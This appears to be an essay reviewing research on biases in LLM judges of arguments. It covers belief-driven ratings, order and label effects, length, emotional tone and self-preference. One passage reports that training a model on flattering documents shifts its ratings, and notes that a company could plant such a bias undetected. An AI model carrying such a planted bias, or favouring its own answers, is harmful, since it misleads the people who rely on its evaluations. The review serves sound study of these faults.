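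Subjective claims would best test this bias in ordinary argument, because expert knowledge can't settle them. But the main reported gaps in ratings come from misinformation and harmful claims, on which the models' opinions are mostly right.

### The invented doctor

With real claims, it is hard to separate what a model believes from what is true. Zahraei and colleagues therefore invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents that praised Anvik and another on 836 that criticised him. They then compared ratings of statements about him before and after training.

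After training on documents that praised Soriel Anvik, the model raised its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" from 1 to 6 and lowered its rating of a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. After training on documents that criticized him, it raised "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7 and lowered "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" from 7 to 1. The ratings shifted to match the documents, whereas a model that had only become more generous or more severe would have moved all its scores in the same direction. This is good evidence that training a model to believe something changes how it rates arguments about it.

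The average shifts, about 1.0 to 1.7 points, are a better guide than these examples. The ratings were already erratic before the training, when some bare statements about an unknown man scored 1 and others scored 7. Scores at either end of the scale can move in only one direction, so picking examples from the ends exaggerates the effect.

According to Zahraei and colleagues, the experiment also rules out the possibility that the models were just tracking the truth, since there is no truth about Anvik. It does rule out greater accuracy as an explanation. But the 1,002 favourable documents are still evidence for the model. A person who had read them would also think Anvik honest, and could reasonably doubt the premises of an attack on him. The test therefore shows what caused the shift, but not whether the shift is a fault. The results for bare assertions show that it is, because even a reader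 who is certain of Anvik's honesty has no reason to call "Soriel Anvik is honest" a persuasive argument.

A company could train a judge on documents that flatter the company and so raise the scores of arguments in its favour. Ordinary tests of the model's abilities would not reveal the change.

### Where in training the gap grows

Many developers refine a model in stages after its initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to a mathematical problem.

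For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y*⁺ and rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

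What a model learns from DPO depends on the preference pairs, because the formula has no term for truth or persuasion. If the preferred answers mostly disagree with false statements and the rejected answers mostly endorse them, DPO will strengthen the model's tendency to approve of true statements, and this tendency may carry over when it grades rhetoric.

Tülu 3 is an open model with a released version from each training stage, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap three times. The figures below are averages over the four prompts.

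| Version of Tülu 3 | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| After DPO | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| After RLVR | 2.41 | 3.17 |

The gap grew by 28% on harmful claims and 34% on misinformation during DPO, and hardly changed afterwards. More than three quarters of the final gap was already there after SFT, so DPO, which Zahraei and colleagues call the critical stage, was critical only to the gap's later growth. The comparison starts with the SFT version, so we can't tell how much of the earlier gap came from SFT and how much from pretraining.

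They also conclude that the source is the training data and not the DPO objective, because the gap appears at all three stages, but this doesn't follow. To separate the two, they would need to train on the same pairs with a different objective, or use DPO with different pairs. It's also possible that DPO made the model use the ends of the scale more, which would widen the gap without any change in the model's beliefs. Comparing the spread of its scores on uncontroversial texts before and after DPO would show whether this happened. Tülu 3 is also only one model, so the same stage may matter less in others.

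### Essays, debates and fact-checks

The same team then tested seven models for the bias in three other tasks, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the essay task, the models rated well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. Gemma-2-9b scored essays that supported a harmful stereotype 3.40 points lower than their counterparts, and GPT-4o-mini scored them 2.76 points lower, but Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 points lower.

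In the debates, both speakers used the same speech structure, but the speaker on the true side scored higher by 2.22 points with Gemma, 2.05 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 with Llama. Swapping the order of the speeches did not remove the gap, because the judge's opinion is about a speech's claims, not its position in the prompt.

Both results extend the finding from single sentences to longer arguments. The objection about false conclusions still applies, because an essay that defends a stereotype may need worse premises than one that attacks it, even with the same structure. The differences between models are stronger evidence that the judge's beliefs affect its ratings, since Gemma and Llama should have penalised the essays by more similar amounts if the lower scores reflected only real faults.

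Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo-3's gap in the debates on harmful claims rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its explanations cited factual accuracy instead of how the speaker had argued. Reasoning may lead a model to recall what it knows about the topic, which helps with answering factual questions but not with rating how well someone argued.

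The fact-checking result is the least convincing. Zahraei and colleagues gave the models an authoritative-looking document that supported a claim, and counted how often they went against the document when the claim contradicted their training. On misinformation, Gemma did so 90% of the time, Llama 89% and OLMo-3 only 19%. Gemma failed badly if the task is to say what a document supports. But a fact-checker trying to find out whether a claim is true should reject a document that says bleach cures COVID-19, and for that task OLMo-3's low rate is the worrying one.

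### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

Beliefs can also affect the models that write the arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for a stance on each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped a question if rewording it changed any model's stance, which left 145. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

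All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same debater on the same question, it usually rated those against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical. They suggest that people tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie because lying takes effort, but they doubt whether this applies to AI.

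A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different tasks. GPT-5-chat had to choose the clearer or better-supported argument, while Haiku had to choose the right stance based on the arguments, which a judge can hardly do without using its own views. In the debates where both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and both speech orders. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same stance.

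Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's own beliefs influenced its ratings. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for Haiku's too. The advantage would then come from Haiku's opinion and not from the debater's conviction. Measuring Haiku's beliefs in advance would have tested this, and the team suggests doing so in future work.

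Only part of the 84.5% is bias. One dilemma asks whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and a model that judges this debate well should reach the same verdict every time. The team dropped questions on which the models wavered, so clear cases like this one are probably over-represented.

GPT-5-chat's preference is also a partial counterexample to the findings on persuasiveness. If it shares the debaters' beliefs, it favoured arguments it disagreed with. This may be because the less obvious side of a dilemma needs more evidence, or because a narrow question about clarity leaves less room for opinion. But nobody measured its beliefs either, and no human rated the arguments.

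### A difference from human motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion that a person wants to reach. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four American political experiments, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models in place of the 8,558 human participants. In one of the original experiments, people read arguments for and against oil drilling or an immigration bill. When they also read that the parties were deeply divided on the issue, they rated the arguments for their own party's position as stronger.

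The models did not follow this pattern. Across the experiments, no model's opinions had a strong positive correlation with the human averages. Two of the experiments also asked for ratings of argument strength, and seven models gave enough answers in each. Kendall's tau between the models' ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 in one experiment and from −0.08 to 0.18 in the other.

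Pate and colleagues' result is compatible with the evidence of prior-belief bias. They tested whether a cue in the prompt, such as news of party conflict, changes a model's ratings in the way it changes people's, but a preference acquired in training can bias a model's ratings without any such cue. Their result suggests that methods for reducing partisan bias in people may not work on LLM judges.

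The models' opinions were also less consistent with their own ratings of the arguments than people's were. Models tended to support a policy more when they rated the case for it as stronger, with a tau of 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. The human figures were 0.79 and 0.90. These higher figures don't show that people are better judges, because people may either form their opinions from the arguments or rate the arguments to suit their opinions.

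Missing answers limit these comparisons. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't answer often enough to be included in any. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) separately tested eight models on whether real arguments would change their minds, and their judgments agreed only slightly with the human labels. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive. The disagreement varied with how an argument was written and which persuasion strategy it used, but not with the type of claim.

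### How far an argument can move the judge

A model can rate arguments by its beliefs and still abandon those beliefs easily. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured models' stances on 107 debated issues in the United States, such as gun control and whether golf is a sport, before and after adding human-written arguments to the prompt. It tested five models on every issue and four more on only the ten most divisive. Without any arguments in the prompt, a model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of the 575 model-issue pairs (38.6%).

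Many stances shifted substantially after the models read arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues before reading any arguments. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B condemned the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in every run after reading only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the stance on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) likewise found that one-sided arguments alone could steer models' answers to polemical questions.

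The benchmark's "open-mindedness" scores look low by comparison, at 5 to 7 out of 100 for the five models that answered on every issue, partly because of the formula. It adds up the changes in stance under one-sided, three-to-one and balanced sets of arguments, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and counts a change only if the model switches sides. A model would score (1 + 2) / 9, or 33 out of 100, if it always started on the "pro" side, switched completely whenever most of the arguments were "con", and otherwise kept its stance. To reach 100, it would have to switch to "con" even after reading only "pro" arguments.

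Asking a model directly for its opinion may not reveal what it would do as a judge. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) therefore uses five-turn conversations and by default takes the model's position from its last answer.

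Triedman and Shmatikov do not say how open-minded a model should be. For a model that answers questions, the right amount depends on the issue and the quality of the arguments. When a model judges argument quality, its own stance shouldn't affect the rating, and a stance that changes easily creates a further problem. If one essay persuades the judge and the next essay in the same prompt argues the opposite, the judge may rate the second lower for contradicting the opinion it formed from reading the first.

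## Order, side labels, length and emotional tone

An LLM judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the texts, the label the prompt gives each speaker, and the length and emotional tone of a speech. To test for this, researchers change one of these features, keep the content as close to the original as they can, and ask for the verdict again. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated such changes for 12 suspected biases in judges of general text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports the same tests on seven LLM judges.

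Whether a changed verdict is a fault depends on the feature:

| Feature | How researchers vary it | When a changed verdict is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the prompt | They swap the two texts, or the order in which the question names the speakers | Always |
| Side labels | They call the speakers B and A instead of A and B | Always |
| Speaking order | They compare debates that one side closed with debates that the other side closed | If the lean exceeds the real advantage of replying last |
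| Length | They ask for longer or shorter versions of an argument | If the extra words add no reasons |
| Layout | They recast a text as a list | If the question is about logic |
| Emotional tone | They rewrite a text with more or less feeling | If the question is about logic and the rewrite kept every reason |

### Separating bias from noise

A verdict can also change by chance, so researchers need to know how often it changes when they repeat the same prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) includes this control for four small models that compared general answers. Judging 100 pairs again in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the model, so chance cannot explain those reversals.

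Without such a control, a high enough reversal rate can still rule out noise. Suppose a judge prefers argument X to argument Y with probability *p* on every run, whatever their order. Its verdicts before and after a swap then differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever text comes first with probability *q*. The winner changes whenever the judge picks the same slot twice, which has probability

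*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

and this is never less than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this reasoning to a Gemma model that reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, a rate that fits a *q* of about 0.88. A rate below 50% could come from noise, a mild position bias or both.

When fewer verdicts change, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because noise should move about as many verdicts one way as the other.

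### Position, labels and the last word in debates

A judge that nearly always answers "B", as Mistral-22B did in Ocampo's test, may favour either the second text or the letter itself. Liu, Liu and He (2024) separated these two possibilities, and a third, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. Both models are long out of date, but the study's design is still useful.

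The models read written debates from the website debate.org and named the winner. Each debate had three to five rounds, and the website's audience had voted on which side argued more convincingly. Liu and colleagues chose 1,300 debates, with 325 for each combination of winning side (Pro, the side in favour, or Con) and closing side. A judge that always agreed with the audience would therefore give each side half the wins, whoever spoke last.

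The prompt ended by asking for the winner's label, such as "A" or "B". To test position, the team compared a version that always named Pro's label first with one that shuffled the order of the labels. To test the labels themselves, they swapped the letters between the sides. The rebuttals would not have made sense if the speeches were rearranged, so to test speaking order they compared debates that Pro closed with debates that Con closed.

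| Comparison, with labels A and B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming Con second, instead of shuffling | 86 verdicts moved to Con, 25 to Pro | 54 to Con, 6 to Pro |
| Calling Con "B" instead of "A" | 178 to Con, 59 to Pro | 36 to Con, 4 to Pro |
| Pro's share of wins when Pro spoke last | 61% | 55% |
| Pro's share of wins when Con spoke last | 33% | 45% |

For the first two comparisons the team used McNemar's test, which considers only the verdicts that changed. If *b* verdicts moved one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

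χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5's position bias, this statistic is (86 − 25)² / 111, or 33.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The table probably understates the effect of position, because shuffling still leaves Con named second in about half of the debates. Swapping the order in all 1,300 debates could change about twice as many verdicts.

Some other labels had much larger effects. Changing Con's label from "1" to "−1" moved 556 of GPT-3.5's verdicts to Con and 33 to Pro. GPT-3.5 then chose Con as the winner in most debates, even among those in which Pro spoke last. The letters M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet but don't usually stand for first and second, produced very little bias. This suggests that the models reacted to the common use of "A" and "B" to mean first and second, and not just to the letters' order.

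Swapping the words "Pro" and "Con" is a less clean test, because the labels then contradict the speeches and a judge could easily become confused and name the wrong speaker. GPT-4's verdicts moved 581 to 6 in favour of whichever speaker had the label "Con". Confusion should move verdicts in both directions, so a preference for the word itself must explain at least part of this shift.

The effect of speaking order is harder to interpret because the last speaker has a real advantage in being able to answer every point without facing a reply. The audience presumably gave credit for this, but the team balanced the debates by audience verdict, so the models' lean shows that they favoured the last speaker more than the audience did. GPT-3.5's lean was also much larger than GPT-4's, although both judged the same debates.

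GPT-3.5 still favoured Pro when both the labels and their positions were shuffled. Liu and colleagues suggest that it tends to agree with the topic of the debate, much as people look for confirmation of a claim they have just read. GPT-4 leaned towards Con under the same conditions, so even models from one developer do not all prefer the affirmative side. GPT-3.5's preference could also be a prior-belief bias, if it happened to agree with most of the propositions in this collection. Testing this would require measuring each model's opinion on every topic, or collecting debates on the same topics with the proposition reversed.

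### Why good accuracy did not reveal the biases

On a sample with the website's natural mix of debates, GPT-3.5 matched 82% of the audience's verdicts and GPT-4 matched 86%, using the side labels that worked best for each. Two members of the team judged 75 debates and matched 77% and 79% of the verdicts. On the same debates, GPT-3.5 matched 80% and GPT-4 matched 84%. By this measure, the models were at least as good as a careful person, despite their biases.

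The natural mix hides the bias towards the last speaker because Con closed about 78% of the debates and won about 60% of them. A rule that always picks the last speaker matches 67.5% of audience verdicts. On such data, a judge that leans towards the last speaker may gain accuracy from its bias. It would lose that gain in a competition where each side closes half the debates.

Biases can also cancel each other. In a small trial, the team asked GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner, a method that other researchers had recommended against position bias. Its verdicts moved towards Pro. The prompt always named Con second, so the shift could have come from a weaker bias towards the side named second, but the team suspects that the explanation added a new bias towards Pro. Naming Pro second would have shown which explanation was right, because a new bias towards Pro would then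 have added to the position bias instead of offsetting it.

GPT-3.5 was also very sensitive to how the question was asked. When the team asked for the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy fell from 82% to 38%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often still named the winner. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. Stronger judges also tend to change fewer verdicts when the order changes, but according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

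### Longer arguments

An argument's length is harder to change than its label without also changing its content. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) provides early evidence that a model judging debates favoured longer arguments. In its debates, two models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge that had not read the story chose between them. Debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often but also wrote more, so Khan's team could not tell whether the arguments had improved or had only become longer.

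They therefore ran a tournament on 291 questions, with debaters told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale, known from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model with strengths on a logarithmic scale:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 400-point lead in rating means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Ratings rose with the word limit, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. In later experiments they rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

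Longer arguments won in the tournament, but this does not show that the judge rewarded length itself. A debater with 300 words can quote more of the story and answer more of the opponent's points. To isolate length, a researcher would need to pad an argument without adding any reasons. The camera argument, for example, could repeat twice that the town needs cameras. If that repetition raised the score for local sufficiency, the judge would be biased, whereas a higher score would be justified if the author had added crash figures from eleven other streets.

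In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik ran two tests of this kind on general answers. When the judges compared a short answer with an expanded one, three of the five preferred the expanded answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the short one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When they compared a complete answer with one cut off before the end, all five chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. So Claude doesn't always prefer fewer words, and word count alone can't explain why three judges preferred the expanded answers. Those answers may have contained something of value, or the judges may have mistaken elaboration for value.

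### Lists, jargon and professional tone

Most tests of this kind start from a list of biases that researchers already suspect. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from cases where people and models disagree and looks for features of the text that explain the disagreement. To measure the strength of each feature's effect, the team takes cases where people and the model agree, changes the feature, and counts how often the model's choice changes.

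According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the team used 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model judgements, from five public collections of preferences. These are the reported average reversal rates:

| Presentation feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
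| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's summary gives 28.6% as the average for all five features, but the five rates average 16.0%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a rate of 39.4% for lists. In a separate test on cases set aside, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's choices. A statistical correction that removes each feature's estimated effect undid about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the biases.

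A reversal is more informative when the model and people initially agreed, because the model then abandons a choice that people shared. But people might also change their minds if they saw the answer as a list, which can be easier to follow and may be better for a recipe or a set of instructions. The reversal departs from human judgement only if people keep their original choice after reading the new version. The two lowest reversal rates also need to be compared with repeats in which nothing was changed, since a judge with some randomness could reverse 8% of close decisions by chance.

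These results concern general answers, and the rates could be quite different for arguments. A list of reasons may look more thorough than a paragraph with the same reasons, but it can leave out the words that connect them. If the camera argument became four bullet points, the crash and the switched-off camera would appear as separate facts, without the claim that one caused the other.

### Rewriting an argument's emotion

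Emotional tone has been better tested on actual arguments. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a set written for research by volunteers or paid writers. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was emotional (E) and the other plain (N). GPT-4o then rewrote E with less emotion and N with more.

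Raters compared E with N, then the calmer E with N, E with the more emotional N, and the two rewritten versions with each other. Each time they chose the more convincing argument or called the two equal. If E did worse once it was calmer, or once N was more emotional, the change counted as positive, meaning that emotion had helped; if E did better, it counted as negative. The raters never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because they might then have applied a general opinion about emotional language instead of judging the argument.

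Five people judged every pair. Emotion did not change between about 54% and 62% of their verdicts, depending on the collection. In the three parliamentary collections, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. On the debate portal, it helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about 18%. In the German research collection, which covered topics such as health, law and finance, emotion hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics call for factual evidence.

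They conclude that when emotion matters, it helps more often than it hurts. This summarizes the parliamentary debates fairly but is weak as a general rule. If all five collections count equally, positive changes exceed negative ones by (3 × 8 + 0 − 16) / 5, or 1.6 points. A different choice of collections could easily have reversed this result.

Some of the changed verdicts must also be noise, since all five raters agreed on at most 16% of the pairs in any collection. The study did not have people judge unchanged pairs again, which would have measured this noise. Noise would produce equal numbers of positive and negative changes, as on the debate portal, although real effects that cancel out would look the same. The difference between the rates of positive and negative changes is therefore better evidence of an effect than the total number of changes.

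The rewriting itself may also cause changes. If raters prefer GPT-4o's polished style, the calmer E will do better against the original N, which counts as negative, and the more emotional N will do better against the original E, which counts as positive. The two errors should roughly cancel in the difference between the rates, but they would still make emotion look more influential than it is.

### Models that react like people on average

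Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 LLMs, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They ran each prompt five times and took the majority answer. Much like the human raters, the models kept about 48% to 68% of their verdicts when the emotional tone changed. Emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt it for every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

The similarity mostly disappears in individual cases. The team tested whether each model could predict the human majority's verdict on a pair, and whether emotion had helped, hurt or made no difference. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which weights the three possible answers equally and is about 0.33 for random guessing. All models scored between 0.32 and 0.49. GPT-4o was usually the best, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

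Similar averages can occur with such low scores because two judges can change the same share of their verdicts but on different arguments. Suppose a person and a model each keep 60% of their verdicts, make a positive change in 22% and a negative one in 18%, independently of each other. Their reactions would match in only 0.60² + 0.22² + 0.18², or about 44%, of cases. This model would pass a test of whether it is too emotional on average, but be little help in predicting which emotional appeal will work on people.

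Noise in the human labels also limits the possible score, especially for emotion's effect, where each label depends on two majority verdicts.

One of the three prompts included an example answer that mentioned a logical fallacy. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model marked emotional arguments down more often than up. Chen and Eger think the example may have led these models to treat emotion as a fallacy. The choice of prompt affected the other models much less.

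### When presentation is part of the quality

In Wachsmuth's taxonomy, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness and arrangement are part of effectiveness. A judge of effectiveness should therefore respond to tone, layout and sometimes length as strongly as the audience does. If a calmer version of the camera argument wins fewer signatures for the petition, its effectiveness score should be lower, but its cogency score should stay the same as long as the rewrite kept every premise.

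That condition is easy to break, because a sentence can be both moving and relevant. "No parent should ever get that phone call" can be cut without changing the argument's logic. But the sentence about the girl's injury is evidence, since the harm crashes cause affects whether a camera is worth its cost. A model told to remove the emotion could reduce her permanent disability to "an accident", and a judge would then be right to lower the score for cogency. In Chen and Eger's check of 50 rewrites, people rated similarity of content 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 allows small differences in detail. That is close enough for studying convincingness, but one missing detail can matter in a strict test of logic.

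Chen and Eger ask which argument is more convincing, a question that does not separate cogency from effectiveness. They regard emotional appeal as a way of persuading and not inherently as a bias. A test for bias would ask the same judge to rate an argument for cogency and for effectiveness, with and without added emotion. If adding emotion raised both scores by the same amount, the judge would probably be giving one general impression twice.

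Another approach treats human preferences as the standard, so a model's lean counts as a bias only where it differs from people's. *Auditing the Judge* takes this approach, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly studies where human and model judgements diverge. By this definition, a judge that prefers long arguments is unbiased if people prefer them just as much, and the workers in Gienapp's study strongly favoured longer arguments. Like majority labels, this standard suits effectiveness better than cogency. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* also cites studies that found biases in human ratings.

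A teacher grading a student essay may want to reward clear writing and good reasoning separately. A developer who trains a model on a single overall preference cannot separate them afterwards, because an answer that wins for better evidence gets the same label as one that wins for a tidier list. Persuasive wording can also raise scores on tasks where only correctness should count. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges remain susceptible to several presentation biases.

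## Preference for machine-written text and the feedback loops that strengthen it

Authorship is harder to test as a source of bias than length or emotion. A researcher can lengthen an argument or remove its emotion and check whether the verdict changes, but no edit can turn a text into the judge's own work and leave everything else the same. Authorship still matters whenever a model judges writing by several models, including itself. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, judges from several developers rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of human experts, so part of the preference for machine-written text may be common to many judges. Self-preference is a judge's narrower tendency to favour its own text, or a related model's, over equally good text from elsewhere.

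### Why a high score for one's own text proves little

A model that picks its own answer over a rival's in 70 of 100 pairs may favour itself, or it may have written the better answer in those pairs. To separate the two, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the share of wins a model gives its own answers and subtract the share that a panel of three other LLMs gives them. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%. By this measure Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points, even though its win rate was above 50%. The panel is only a stand-in for quality, and it agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100 pairs.

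Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as the standard and separate quality from favouritism with a regression, a formula fitted to many scores at once. Leaving out a term for the dimension of quality, it is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × (human score) + *g* (if the judge wrote the text) + *f* (if a related model wrote it)

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency, *b* is how closely its scores follow the human ones, *g* is its self-preference, and *f* is its favouritism towards models from the same family. In the study's example, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25. If two texts both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's text 0.40 and its own 0.65. But if its own text has a human score of only 0.2, the judge gives it 0.41, almost the same as the better text. The two scores then look fair, although *g* is still 0.25.

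Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries, and then judged all 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators also scored every answer on six dimensions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. A self-preference of about 0.02 was enough to matter in a comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

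The regression treats the human score as the true quality, so any quality that the annotators miss can end up in *g*. Suppose a model's answers are 0.10 better than the rest, but the annotators notice only 0.04 of the difference. If the model scores the full difference when acting as judge, it will appear to favour its own answers by about 0.06. This risk is real here because the average Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was only 0.28. On "logical robustness", the dimension closest to cogency, alpha was 0.14, even though all three annotators gave the same score 87% of the time. Like kappa, alpha falls when one score dominates.

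GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models, so some of their apparent self-preference could reflect quality that the human scores missed. But the much weaker GPT-3.5 also favoured its own output, and the estimates hardly changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other LLMs, which suggests that missed quality is not the whole explanation.

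### When a weak judge guesses

A judge can also pick its own worse answer by accident, because a model that can't answer a question may be unable to recognise a good answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by taking questions on which the judge's answer was inferior, replacing that answer with another model's inferior answer, and checking whether the judge chooses it just as often. The paper counts a choice rate as self-preference only to the extent that the judge picks its own inferior answer more often than the other model's.

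They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 16 models. On average, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and half of the results lost their statistical significance. The figures for the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, show what the correction does:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
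|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose almost at random, whoever had written the answer. This casts doubt on a conclusion in *Beyond the Surface*, whose answers Roytburg's team reused. Chen and colleagues reported there that larger models show less self-preference, with scores of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a judge that guesses will pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the method will produce a self-preference score of 42 points even though the judge doesn't favor its own answers.

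After the correction, the larger Qwen models show more self-preference than the smaller ones, but that trend may also be partly an artefact. The correction replaces the original with another losing answer without matching how narrowly each lost, and a 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers are probably better than most.

### Twenty models and equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality by comparing only answers that are similarly good. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The team treated two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. When three human experts sorted a set of deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with these labels 79.8% of the time.

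Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. It was counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so both times. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of equally good answers by others, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral.

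Most of the models that judged well were still biased for or against themselves. Thirteen models picked the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs with a large gap in quality. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three were in between. Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models are often more biased, but the data support this less well. The thirteen all scored between 81 and 87 on this test. With 100 pairs each, chance alone moves a score by about four points, so the test can distinguish these models from ones that guess but can't rank them.

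The method also does not establish why a judge prefers its own answers. A judge that prefers lists and also writes lists will still appear to favour itself, although the team holds that the baseline removes a general preference for some style or length. Under the study's definition, each pair of outside answers can enter the baseline with either answer as the target, so a preference for lists raises the rate for one target and lowers it for the other. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes, and subtracting it corrects for inconsistency but not for a preference for lists.

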